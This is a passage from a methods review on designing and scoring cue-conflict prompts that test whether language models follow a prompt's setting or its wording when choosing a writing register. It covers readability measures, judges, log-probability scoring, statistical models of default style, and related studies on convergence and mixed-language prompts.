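- There were three levels of word confusion, such as "then" for "than".
- There were four levels of typing errors, from none to 20% of eligible words.

This 4×3×4 design gives 48 versions of a request. The researchers combined these with ten applicants with fixed grades and experience and three phrasings of the question to make 1,440 prompts. Four models answered each prompt three times. Five of the 17,280 attempts failed, which left 17,275 responses.

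They defined complexity by the Flesch–Kincaid grade, a readability formula that estimates the US school grade a reader would need:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The four levels covered grades 4–6, 7–9, 10–12 and 13–20. One applicant wrote "I want to get a master's degree in computer science" at the lowest level and "I find myself contemplating the pursuit of a master's degree in computer science" at the highest.

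The researchers wrote the third level by hand, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the others. If a rewrite missed its grade band, the model tried again, up to 20 times. GPT-5.4 Mini then compared the rewrite with the original and rejected it if the facts or the question had changed. Using another company's model for the check made it less likely that both models would miss the same errors.

The check wasn't perfect. In the original computer science request, the applicant asked how the programs' "research strengths" would affect the chances of admission. In the most formal version, the applicant asked about "research strengths and institutional priorities", which is a slightly different question. People should therefore read the final prompts as well.

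Some content is also hard to rewrite. In a second study, the researchers rewrote questions from three reasoning tests and kept only those for which all four versions passed the check, which was between 13% and 18% of the questions. A style test with a filter this strict would measure behaviour on requests that are easy to rephrase, which may not be typical.

The Flesch–Kincaid grade is only a rough guide to register. It counts syllables and sentence breaks, so "caterpillar" raises the grade even though the word is common in picture books. The plain description of the rabbit scores 2.2, the neutral one 6.7 and the scholarly one 14.6. The scores show that the three differ in complexity, but only readers can judge whether the scholarly one sounds like a journal article.

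### How prompt length reversed a result

The most formal requests in the graduate school study averaged 162 words, while the other three levels averaged between 115 and 118. The rewriting model could reach a high grade with longer words or longer sentences, and it tended to add words overall.

This changed the main result. Before any correction, each step up in complexity was associated with 0.27 more schools in the response. After a correction for prompt length, each step was associated with 0.44 fewer, or about 1.3 fewer between the simplest and the most formal requests. The correction used a regression of this form:

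$$\text{schools} = a_m + \beta_V V + \beta_T T + \beta_W W + \beta_L L + \text{error}$$

Here $V$, $T$ and $W$ are the levels of complexity, typing errors and word confusions. $L$ is the length of the prompt, and $a_m$ is a baseline for each model. The coefficient $\beta_V$ estimates how the number of schools changes with each step in complexity when the length stays the same. Without $L$ in the equation, $\beta_V$ also picks up the effect of length:

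$$+0.275 \approx -0.444 + 0.719$$

The 0.719 is the part of the uncorrected result that the regression attributes to longer prompts. It was large enough to make a negative effect of complexity look positive.

The researchers corrected for prompt length but not response length. The wording of a request can itself make the response longer or shorter, so correcting for response length would remove part of the effect they wanted to measure.

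The size of the corrected effect is less certain than the reversal might suggest. Only prompts at the most formal level were longer, so long prompts and very formal prompts were mostly the same prompts. The regression can separate length from formality only by assuming that extra words have the same effect at every level. It also has no term for the applicant or the phrasing of the question, both of which could affect the length of the prompt and the number of schools named. The results also varied by model. After the correction, GPT-5.4 Mini showed no clear effect, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Mistral Small named fewer schools.

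The analysis is much easier when a cue doesn't change the prompt's length. Typing errors are an example, because a misspelled word still counts as one word. Each step up in errors shortened the responses by about nine words, with or without the correction for prompt length.

Matching the length of the prompts from the start is therefore better. Both rabbit descriptions have 40 words, but the scholarly version reaches grade 14.6 because it uses longer words and joins four sentences into two. A stricter match would also equalize the number of tokens, because a model may split "recumbent" into several.

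### Position, paraphrases and matched controls

The order of the cues could affect the result. In the rabbit prompts, the setting comes first and the description of the events comes last. If the model gave more weight to recent text, it would seem to follow the wording of that description over the setting. Half of the prompts should therefore put the setting last.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) used this kind of control in a test of factual recall. Its prompts stated a false capital for a country, and the researchers measured whether models repeated it or gave the capital they had learned in training. They moved the false statement to different places around a block of filler text and varied the length of the filler. They also replaced the short false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. This made the false answer more likely in all 31 models, raising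 its probability by a median of 0.19. A cue that takes up more of the prompt may therefore have more influence. The description in the rabbit prompts has 40 words and the setting has only 13, so a version that describes the audience more fully would be worth testing.

Each version of a prompt also needs several paraphrases. If only one scholarly description exists, an effect could come from the word "recumbent" rather than from scholarly phrasing in general. Another description could begin, "At nightfall, an immature rabbit fails to detect the presence of its mother." The settings need paraphrases too, such as a story "to read aloud at the end of the day to a child who has just started school". Nieth and colleagues wrote four additional templates for their stability check, and the graduate school study used three phrasings of its question.

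None of the prompts should tell the model how to write. Instructions such as "use short sentences", "keep it simple" or "in an academic tone" would add a third cue, besides wording and setting, that could decide the outcome. Standing instructions that the user doesn't see, such as a developer's request for a friendly tone, would do the same. Researchers should also run each prompt in a new conversation, so that the model doesn't imitate its earlier answers.

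Controls are most informative when they differ from the conflict prompt in just one respect. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) adapted the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. One of its prompts says that a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", then asks for a word related to "doctor". "Forest" fits the glossary, and "hospital" fits the usual meaning. The control replaces "doctor" with a word that has little meaning of its own and keeps the same two possible answers. Any difference in the results is then more likely to come from the familiar meaning of "doctor". The rabbit set likewise repeats the setting sentence word for word in the conflict prompt and its setting-only control.

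### Checking that the cues are recognisable and balanced

People should check each cue before a model sees the prompts, because Kim and colleagues found that participants often couldn't name the textures in the vision test. For the rabbit prompts, some raters could read a description without its setting and say what kind of text it seems to come from. Others could read only the setting and choose which of two finished texts would suit it. Before the main study in their German reading experiment, Pescuma and colleagues similarly had people rate the formality of both the context and target sentences online, then used those ratings to choose the final 32 items.

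Raters might recognise both cues almost every time, which would show that the cues are clear but not that they are equally strong. It could help to ask raters how confident they are, and how odd a finished text would be if it ignored each cue. The balance can only be approximate, because setting and wording have no common unit of strength.

Cues that are balanced for people may also not be balanced for a model. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* dealt with this by measuring each model's errors when it had only one cue, then calculating how much weight an ideal observer would give each cue. A style test has no single correct answer to measure errors against, but the single-cue controls can provide a rough equivalent. Suppose 95% of a model's outputs have the expected register when it has only the setting, and 60% do when it has only the wording. The wording is then the weaker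 cue for that model, so it would be unsurprising if the model favored the setting in the conflict prompts.

Researchers could vary the strength of the wording in steps, much as the graduate school study used four levels of complexity, rather than search for one perfectly balanced pair. They could keep the setting the same, make the description gradually more scholarly, and record when, if ever, the story becomes more scholarly too. Two models that both write a simple story at the first step might differ greatly in how much scholarly wording it takes to change their style.

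## How do you tell which cue won?

A model answers a cue-conflict prompt in free text, so researchers have to measure the register of that text to tell which cue the model followed. If the output is plain, the model followed the setting in the story conflict and the wording in the article conflict.

### Measuring the register of an output

The cheapest measure is a readability formula such as the Flesch–Kincaid grade. Two invented outputs show how far wrong it can go:

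> At dusk the kit lost its dam. The kit searched by scent. The dam came back.

> The little rabbit looked under the tree and he looked behind the log and he looked in the long grass and then he saw his mummy and she gave him a great big hug.

The text about the kit reads like a biologist's field notes ("kit" and "dam" are technical words for a young rabbit and a mother animal). But every word has one syllable, so the text's grade is −1.7. The text about the hug is obviously for a small child, but its grade is 11.2 because it is one long sentence.

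*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) lists several constructions that can make prose both shorter and harder to read, such as leaving "that" out of a relative clause, stacking three or more nouns, or turning a noun into a verb, as in "calendar it". A formula based on length cannot detect this kind of difficulty. Most outputs are probably less extreme than these examples, so the grade is still a useful rough check on a large number of texts.

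Counts of grammatical features are closer to what linguists mean by register. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) uses Biber's list of 66 features, which includes nominalisations, hedges and several types of clause. Its passages are about 500 words long, and counts in shorter texts are much less stable. If a feature occurs 20 times per 1,000 words, an output of 150 words should contain three examples on average, but anything from one to five would be unremarkable. Researchers therefore need to combine many features or pool many outputs.

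Testers also need to know how large a difference has to be before it matters. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) scales the difference between model and human texts by how much two consecutive passages of human text differ. A style test could use the same unit. Grammatical counts still miss many differences in vocabulary, such as the one between "The juvenile looked under the tree" and "The bunny looked under the tree", which have the same grammar.

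A trained classifier can use vocabulary and grammar together. Researchers would train it on children's stories and journal articles, and it would learn to estimate how likely a new text is to be either one. It might learn the topic instead of the register, and classify anything about a lost rabbit as a story. Training it on pairs of texts that report the same events in different registers would make this less likely.

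Classifiers can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. Reinhart and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish human writing from a particular model's output. Accuracy was typically 93% to 98%, even when the training and test texts came from different general collections. It fell considerably on scientific abstracts, and classifiers trained on the output of models without instruction tuning did no better than guessing. The abstracts differed in both genre and the model used, so either difference could explain the drop. Outputs from conflict prompts may be just as unfamiliar to a classifier trained only on ordinary stories and articles.

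### Judges who do not see the prompt

People or language models can also read each output and label it plain, scholarly, mixed or neither. These judges should not see the prompt, because if they know a text is for a five-year-old, they may rate how well it suits a child instead of identifying its register.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) measured how much extra information can affect a judge. Six models labelled each other's responses, and each judge saw the prompt and a note about what the item was meant to test. When the judges relabelled a sample of 216 responses with the same information, they repeated the original label 96.3% of the time. Without the note, they repeated it 86.6% of the time, so the labels depended on more than the responses. The note may have helped the judges understand the task as well as biasing them, and these responses concerned values and reasoning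 rather than style.

The same study includes a small check on style, with 20 items that each have a base prompt requesting no style and a second version explicitly requesting one. All six models adopted the requested style on at least 18 of the 20 explicit requests, while no model used it on more than five of the base prompts. The judges agreed well on the responses to the explicit requests (Fleiss' kappa of 0.789). They scored each response by its dominant register, so a response with one sentence out of style could still be a full match, while one that started in the requested style and then reverted to the default was a partial match.

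This check shows that the models can follow a direct request for a style and that judges can largely agree on whether they did. The items contain no conflict, so they can't show which of two conflicting cues a model would follow. The judges also saw the request. Jalal-Kamali used the items only to validate the benchmark and based no findings on them.

Hiding the prompt doesn't completely hide the setting. A judge who reads "Once upon a time" knows the text is a story, and may call it plain despite the "maternal caregivers" in the next line. Judges could label individual sentences in random order, but they would miss how the register develops over the text.

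### Comparing two prepared continuations

Researchers can avoid judging free text by writing two continuations themselves, one plain and one scholarly, and comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to them. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, used this method with short answers. They tested models that accept both images and text, with conflicts such as a photograph of a blue sky and a passage that describes the sky as grey. For an answer $A$ with $L$ tokens $a_1, \ldots, a_L$ after a prompt $c$, the score is

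$$\ell(A \mid c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P(a_i \mid c, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

Each answer's score is its average log probability per token. Without averaging, longer answers would usually score lower because they contain more tokens. The difference between the two answers' scores measures the model's preference.

The method gives a precise number for every prompt, but small details of form can change that number. The model Gemma3 wrote "No" when it answered freely but gave very little probability to the prepared answer, lowercase "no". Barua and colleagues therefore began its answers with "The answer is". In a check on 90 examples, this raised the median combined probability of the two prepared answers, at the first token where they differed, from about 0.00000003 to 0.595.

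The preferences also didn't always match what the models chose. When Barua and colleagues let the models reason and then pick one of the two answers, the choice agreed with the measured preference 75% to 82% of the time, counting only cases where swapping the options' letters didn't change the choice. For the strongest third of preferences, agreement was 82% to 94%.

The gap could be wider for stories. A model might assign a higher probability to the researcher's plain story than to the researcher's scholarly one, yet write scholarly prose when it answers freely. Researchers can at least correct for peculiarities of the two prepared texts by also scoring them after the no-cue prompt and reporting how much the conflict prompt changes the preference.

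### Setting bias and coverage

Once each output has a label, two numbers summarise the results. Let $N_s$ be the number of outputs that clearly follow the setting, $N_w$ the number that clearly follow the wording, and $N$ the total number of outputs. Then

$$\text{setting bias} = \frac{N_s}{N_s + N_w} \qquad\qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{N_s + N_w}{N}$$

Setting bias is the share of clear outputs that follow the setting. Coverage is the share of all outputs that are clear. The table shows results for two imaginary models with 200 outputs each.

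| | Setting | Wording | Unclear | Setting bias | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96 | 24 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 16 | 4 | 180 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The two models have the same setting bias, but Model A followed the setting in 48% of its outputs and Model B in only 8%. Reporting setting bias without coverage would hide this difference, a weakness Kim and colleagues criticised in shape bias.

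Low coverage also makes the setting bias less certain. If the outputs were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from 0.72 to 0.86 for Model A and from 0.58 to 0.92 for Model B. But outputs from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty would probably be larger for both models.

An output may be unclear because the model mixed the two registers, wrote in an intermediate one, or asked what the user wanted. Models differ a lot in how often they ask. In one set of 100 requests in Jalal-Kamali's main study, Claude Opus 4.7 asked for clarification 60 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Asking is a reasonable response to a prompt as odd as the rabbit request, so evaluators should count it separately from garbled stories.

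The rule for what counts as clear also affects coverage. If researchers count texts below grade 5 as plain and texts above grade 11 as scholarly, more outputs will be unclear than if they split all texts at grade 8. They should choose the rule before they see the results.

### A graded index

Labels discard information about outputs that lie between the two registers. A graded index keeps it by comparing the conflict prompt with the two single-cue controls:

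$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{wording-only score} - \text{conflict score}}{\text{wording-only score} - \text{setting-only score}}$$

The score can be any numerical measure of register. An index of 0 means the output scores the same as when the model has only the wording, and an index of 1 means it scores the same as when the model has only the setting. Suppose the average grade is 13 with scholarly wording only, 3 with the story setting only, and 5 with both. The index is then (13 − 5) / (13 − 3) = 0.8, so the conflict outputs are four fifths of the way from the wording-only score to the setting-only score.

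The index is unreliable if the controls have similar grades. For example, if the wording-only grade is 7, the setting-only grade is 6 and the conflict grade is 5, the index is 2. That is little evidence of the cues' relative influence, because neither cue made much difference by itself.

Even a sensible value can be misleading, because an average can hide a mixture. There are at least two ways to get an average grade of 5 from ten outputs:

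- All ten outputs have a grade of 5.
- Eight outputs have a grade of 3 and two have a grade of 13.

The index is 0.8 in both cases. But every story in the uniform set is slightly more difficult, while the mixed set has eight simple stories and two scholarly ones. A parent using a model that produced the mixed set would get an unsuitable story one time in five.

This happens with real models. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, models estimated a marker's position from an image and a sentence that gave a range. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated range. An average weight of 0.3 on the image therefore often meant that a model copied the text most of the time and used the image the rest of the time. Plotting all the scores would reveal such a mixture, and plotting them sentence by sentence would reveal a story that starts simply and turns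 scholarly halfway through.

### How a default style can look like a preference

A simple statistical model shows how strongly a default style can distort the results of conflict prompts. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that something happens to the probability that it doesn't. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and positive log-odds mean a probability above 50%.

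$$\text{log-odds(plain output)} = b_0 + b_s s + b_w w$$

Here $s$ is +1 if the setting calls for plain prose and −1 if it calls for scholarly prose, and $w$ is +1 for plain wording and −1 for scholarly wording. The weights $b_s$ and $b_w$ measure each cue's influence, and $b_0$ represents the default style. The next table uses the illustrative values $b_0 = 1.5$ and $b_s = b_w = 0.5$.

| Prompt | $s$ | $w$ | Log-odds | Plain outputs | Outputs that match the setting |
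|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story, plain wording | +1 | +1 | 2.5 | 92% | 92% |
| Story, scholarly wording | +1 | −1 | 1.5 | 82% | 82% |
| Article, plain wording | −1 | +1 | 1.5 | 82% | 18% |
| Article, scholarly wording | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 62% | 38% |

The two cues have exactly the same weight, so they cancel out in both conflicts and leave only the default style. That default is so strong here that most outputs are plain even when both cues call for scholarly prose. This is why the setting seems to win easily in the story conflict and the wording seems to win just as easily in the article conflict.

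Using all four prompts separates the weights from the default. If $L_1$ to $L_4$ are the log-odds in the order of the table, then

$$b_s = \frac{L_1 + L_2 - L_3 - L_4}{4} \qquad\qquad b_w = \frac{L_1 - L_2 + L_3 - L_4}{4}$$

Both formulas give 0.5 for the values in the table, and the four log-odds average $b_0 = 1.5$. The calculation assumes that each cue has the same influence in every prompt. It also leaves out unclear outputs, so researchers would still have to report coverage.

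### What is known about default styles

The positive default in the example is only an illustration, and much of the evidence suggests that models lean the other way. Reinhart and colleagues gave models the first 500 words or so of each of thousands of human texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They asked for 500 more words in the same style and compared the result with what the human author had written next. GPT-4o used two features typical of dense, noun-heavy prose more often than the human authors did. It used nominalisations 2.1 times as often, and present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility" in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", 5.3 times as often.

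Llama 3 models without instruction tuning were much closer to the human rates than the tuned versions, so instruction tuning is a likely source of the dense style, at least in that family. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) similarly found that essays involving a language model had 50% fewer pronouns and 14% more nouns than essays people wrote themselves.

If the default in the rabbit test were $b_0 = -1.5$, with the same equal weights as before, only 18% of outputs would be plain in either conflict. The wording would then seem to win in the story conflict and the setting in the article conflict, the reverse of the earlier result.

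Reinhart and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old. Clark and colleagues studied nine newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. All nine used rare word combinations more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail". This style is hard to read but not scholarly, so a scale from plain to scholarly may not describe it well.

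Clark and colleagues also found large differences between model families and even between versions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of features linked to difficulty. An estimate of one model's default may not apply to its successor.

A model's default habits can persist even when a user asks for a different style. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews imitating particular people, and each model's reviews still formed a distinct cluster. But GPT-4's explanations in *ELI-Why* showed that the default isn't always dense or formal, so $b_0$ has to come from the rabbit prompts.

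### Strong cues and heavily weighted cues

If the setting still has the larger estimated weight after a correction for the default style, the model may give more importance to settings in general, or this particular setting may have been the more informative cue. Research on how people combine information from their senses provides a way to think about the difference.

Ernst and Banks (2002) asked people to judge the height of a ridge that they could both see and touch. The apparatus could make the visible height differ slightly from the height they felt. If people combine the two estimates in the way that gives the least variable result, the weight on vision should be

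$$w_V = \frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2 + 1/\sigma_H^2}$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_H^2$ are the variances of estimates from vision alone and touch alone. A cue with a lower variance is more reliable and gets more weight. If estimates from touch vary four times as much as those from vision, vision gets a weight of 0.8 and touch gets 0.2.

Ernst and Banks measured each person's precision with one sense at a time, then added visual noise to the picture of the ridge. The weight on vision predicted from their reported precision falls from about 0.82 without noise to about 0.15 with the most noise, and the observed weights were similar. People mostly followed vision when the picture was clear and touch when it was noisy, so neither sense was dominant in general. Ernst and Banks calculated the observed weights with a formula of the same form as the graded index, based on how far the perceived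 height had moved from the height specified by touch towards the height specified by vision.

Language models don't necessarily combine cues this well. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, gave nine models similar estimation tasks with text and images. GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect with text alone but used the images inefficiently when it had both. We therefore can't infer how a model combines cues from its accuracy with single cues.

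Barua and colleagues separated the strength of a cue from the weight that a model gives it. They measured how much the text alone and the image alone changed the log-odds of an answer, then estimated the two weights from cases with both. The resulting formula has the same form as the one for style:

$$\text{log-odds(text answer)} = \pi_0 + \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V$$

The evidence from the text is $e_T$, the evidence from the image is $e_V$, and $\pi_0$ is the model's preference given only the question. With two fitted weights, this formula accounted for between 69% and 86% of the variation in four models' preferences, on combinations of blurred images and garbled text not used to fit the weights. A rule that always followed the stronger cue did considerably worse.

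In one set of questions about real-world scenes, the model Qwen3.5 gave text about two thirds as much weight as images. But the text provided 2.9 times as much evidence, because it included the answer explicitly, while the model had to interpret the image. The text therefore contributed almost twice as much to the result. Someone who looked only at the answers could have concluded that the model gave more weight to text than to images.

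The same could happen with the rabbit prompts. Suppose a model has no default preference, the story setting alone raises the log-odds of a plain output by 2, and the scholarly wording alone lowers them by 1. If the setting has a weight of 0.75 in the conflict and the wording has a weight of 1, the log-odds are 0.75 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0.5, so 62% of outputs are plain. The setting wins despite its lower weight. If a more scholarly description lowers the log-odds by 2 instead of 1, the share of plain outputs drops to 38%, and the wording wins even though the weights haven't changed.

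The comparison with perception has limits. A cue to a ridge's height can be reliable because it is close to the true height, but a style norm has no physical quantity to compare a cue with. Ernst and Banks also never let the heights indicated by the two senses differ by more than 11%, and suggested that people might ignore one sense if the difference were larger. The two registers in a cue-conflict prompt are deliberately far apart, so a model might ignore one cue even if it would blend milder ones.

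## Which cue do language models follow in related experiments?

The closest evidence comes from experiments that share only part of the cue-conflict design. In some, the prompt describes a setting but includes no wording that conflicts with it. Others measure how closely a model's output resembles the surrounding language, whether or not the setting calls for a resemblance. A few create a conflict, but mostly over something other than style, such as whether to answer in English or Korean. The results apply to the models named here, and newer models may behave differently.

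### Adapting to a setting without a conflict

A model that can't write for children when the prompt has no conflicting cues is unlikely to do so when the wording suggests another style. In *StoryLens*, Cui, Mei and colleagues (2026) compared how four models rewrote stories for children, as a pilot for a larger project on adapting fiction to readers' tastes.

| Model | Words per sentence | Clauses per sentence | Basic words | Advanced words |
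|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 1.18 | 91.6% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.7 | 1.41 | 92.9% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11.9 | 1.21 | 86.8% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 15.7 | 1.62 | 89.1% | 4.9% |

Basic words are those in the two lowest levels of a six-level scale for language learners, and advanced words are those in the top three. Claude 3.5 wrote sentences more than twice as long as GPT-5's, but their vocabularies differed much less. DeepSeek R1 had the hardest vocabulary, although its sentences were shorter than Claude 3.5's. A model can therefore adopt one part of a register and miss another. Ranking the four models by sentence length alone would give a different order from ranking them by vocabulary alone.

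The pilot is weak evidence. Cui and colleagues give neither the prompt nor the number of stories, and they have no matching figures for adult readers, so it is unclear how much each model changed its usual writing to suit children. Some of the long sentences could also have come from the original stories, which the models were given to rewrite.

Nieth and colleagues had a firmer standard of comparison, because they collected human texts from the same situations that their prompts described. They tested Apertus 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 32B and 8B, and Gemma 3 27B and 12B on conversations, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, short stories and news reports. For each text they counted 67 grammatical features. They then measured the distance between the human texts $H$ and the model's texts $M$:

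$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}(H,H) + \bar{k}(M,M) - 2\,\bar{k}(H,M)$$

Here $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity between pairs of texts, so the formula compares similarity within each group with similarity across the groups. If the two groups have the same mix of features, the terms cancel and the distance is close to 0. Two samples of 600 human texts rarely differed by more than about 0.0025. All seven models exceeded that in every register, and by the most in conversation, where they used a less involved style than real speakers. Including up to three human examples in the prompt usually helped only a little.

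The Qwen models were the most human-like in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus 70B was the most human-like in research papers and how-to articles.

The models may still have responded to the setting despite these distances. A model's imitation of a chat could have too few contractions for real speech and still look nothing like a research paper. A cue-conflict test requires only that a model can produce two registers that readers can tell apart, which is much easier than matching the human mix of features.

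In the stability check with reworded conversation prompts, the models kept the same order from most to least human-like. This is weak evidence that wording matters little when the situation stays fixed. At least one rewording was slight, changing "You are tasked with writing a conversation" to "Your task is to write a multi-speaker conversation", and both sound like workplace instructions. The order would also stay the same if a new wording shifted every model's output by a similar amount.

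### How much models copy the language around them

People tend to adopt some of the language of whoever they are talking to, which linguists call convergence. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested whether models do the same. They took film scripts, radio interviews and written dialogues about daily life, gave a model at least the first five turns, and had it write one speaker's remaining turns. The 16 models were the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 (1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1, 3, 8 and 70 billion).

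For length and for common grammatical words such as pronouns and articles, the researchers scored how well a reply matched the turn before it:

$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

If the previous turn has 12 words and the reply has 8, the match in length is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. The researchers also measured how many words and names the reply repeated. They compared each model's reply with the line the human author wrote at that point and with a random line from another conversation.

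In 44 of the 48 combinations of sixteen models and three collections, the model's grammatical words matched the previous turn significantly better than a random line did. The models' replies matched the previous turn's length more closely than the human-written lines did in 30 combinations, and reused more of its words in 38. Instruction-tuned models generally converged less than pretrained ones, though they repeated names more often than people did.

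A model can produce a close match without copying. The largest pretrained Llama model used fewer quantifiers (words such as "some" and "many") than people did, whether or not the previous turn contained one. Only 27% of the reference turns had a quantifier, so a model that never used any would match the other 73% without adapting.

A poor match can also be misleading. In one dialogue, a shop assistant points out the shelf of over-the-counter medicine. The pretrained Gemma 27B replied "Thank you", and the instruction-tuned version replied "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?" The tuned version often added conjunctions like this "and", which made it look less responsive to the previous speaker. Its lower convergence therefore came partly from its default style rather than from closer attention to the situation.

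The models also distinguished between the two speakers. On most measures, a model's first reply resembled the earlier turns of the character it had taken over more than the other character's, as the human lines did. A model that only continued the most recent wording would not produce this pattern. The speaker's identity is part of the setting, so the setting affected which wording the model copied here.

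Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, moved from prepared dialogues to real conversations between users and ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 at the time. The sample covered eight languages, with up to 5,000 conversations in each. Its measure avoids the problem with quantifiers because it subtracts how often a feature $t$ occurs anyway:

$$\text{convergence} = P(\text{reply has } t \mid \text{message has } t) - P(\text{reply has } t)$$

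If 40% of all replies contain a negative word such as "not", but 61% of replies to messages with a negative word do, the convergence is 0.21. That was ChatGPT's score for negation in English. Its average for grammatical words was 0.068, compared with 0.035 for its users. For common nouns, ChatGPT scored 0.442 and its users 0.141. ChatGPT converged more than its users in all eight languages. Users converged towards ChatGPT about as much as people did towards each other in two collections of human dialogue.

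The large score for nouns is hard to interpret as style, because a useful answer to a question about a file will usually contain the word "file". Nouns also had more chances to recur in ChatGPT's replies, since the English conversations averaged about 2,560 tokens, compared with 130 in one of the human collections. Grammatical words are better evidence because they depend less on the topic. Long replies probably lower the convergence scores for these words, as almost any long reply contains an article and a pronoun regardless of what the user wrote.

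Based on both studies, the scholarly rabbit request would probably make a model's phrasing more scholarly. The studies can't show whether the bedtime setting would outweigh that effect, because neither assessed which style each conversation called for.

### When a prompt mixes two languages

Conflicts between languages are closer to the rabbit request, and they are easier to score because software can distinguish Korean from English far more reliably than plain prose from scholarly prose. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested which language a model answers in when a prompt contains both and doesn't specify which to use.

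Their simpler prompts use the grammar of one language and a few phrases from the other, such as an English question about why people do warm-up sets, with "warm-up sets" in Korean. Speakers of both languages expect an answer in the language that supplies the grammar. In the harder prompts, the user gives an instruction in one language about a text in the other. Someone who asks in Korean for a summary of an English article wants the summary in Korean, but someone who asks in Korean for corrections to an English draft wants the corrected draft in English. The expected language therefore depends on what the text is for, much as a style norm does. Native speakers labelled the prompts, and the researchers kept those on which at least two labellers agreed.

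The models were Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.1, Qwen 2.5 Instruct, EXAONE 4 and OLMo 3.1 Instruct. They answered in the expected language 61% to 86% of the time on the simpler prompts and 58% to 68% on the harder ones.

Most of the errors were Korean answers to questions with English grammar. When the grammar was Korean, the models answered in Korean more than 99% of the time. When it was English, Gemini 3 Pro answered in English only 22% of the time and GPT-5.1 only 24%. The grammar clearly had some influence, because the models almost never answered in English when it was Korean. But a general lean towards Korean had more influence. This lean resembles a default style, which can make a model seem to follow one cue in a style test. GPT-5.1 also leaned away from English when English questions contained Chinese phrases, answering in English 9% of the time.

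Among the English questions, the models were more likely to answer in Korean if more of the characters were Korean or if the last word was Korean. The first word had no comparable effect. These are correlations across existing prompts, and questions that end in Korean could differ from the others in other ways. Still, the correlations are consistent with the models responding to how much text is in each language and where it appears.

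### When sentence structure outweighs meaning

A sentence pattern can act as a cue by itself. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of word types. "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" both follow the template adverb, verb, name, verb, and a model still answered "France" to the nonsense question.

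A model could give that answer because it strongly associates Paris with France, without using the sentence pattern. To separate the two explanations, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 sentences in which each kind of fact had its own pattern. For example, sentences about a place's country had the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They then tested the models on each fact with its own pattern and with patterns from other kinds of fact.

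| Change to the sentence (OLMo 2 13B, instruction-tuned) | Expected answer, own pattern | Expected answer, another fact's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 40% |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Words replaced at random | 13% | 24% |
| Reworded with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

The model had learned the same facts in both columns, but it gave far fewer expected answers when the sentence had the wrong pattern. In the right pattern, replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference. But random words lowered the score to 13%, so the pattern alone wasn't sufficient.

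The training data made this outcome more likely. The researchers deliberately kept the sentences vague, so "a fundamental association" could refer to a country, a birthplace or an employer. That made the sentence pattern the best available clue to which fact the model should supply, and the model learned to use it. The experiment shows that a model can learn to rely on form instead of meaning, but not that ordinary training usually has this effect.

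Tests of existing models were less conclusive. Shaib and colleagues had models label the sentiment of tweets, with the instructions reworded using synonyms. When the template was one they classed as foreign to the task, OLMo 2 7B's score fell from 85% to 48%, GPT-4o's from 69% to 36% and GPT-4o mini's from 100% to 44%, while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 33%. The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that those models had trained on the relevant data.

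The way the researchers sorted the templates is also a problem. They counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and as foreign if it didn't. A model that fails with one phrasing will often fail with a close synonym, so some drop would appear even if sentence patterns had no special influence. The fine-tuning experiment doesn't have this flaw, because there the researchers assigned the patterns themselves.

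In the rabbit request, then, replacing "juvenile" and "recumbent" with easier words might not remove the scholarly cue. "Following maternal return" has both the vocabulary and the structure of a journal article, and a model could respond to either.

### An instruction against a contrary pattern

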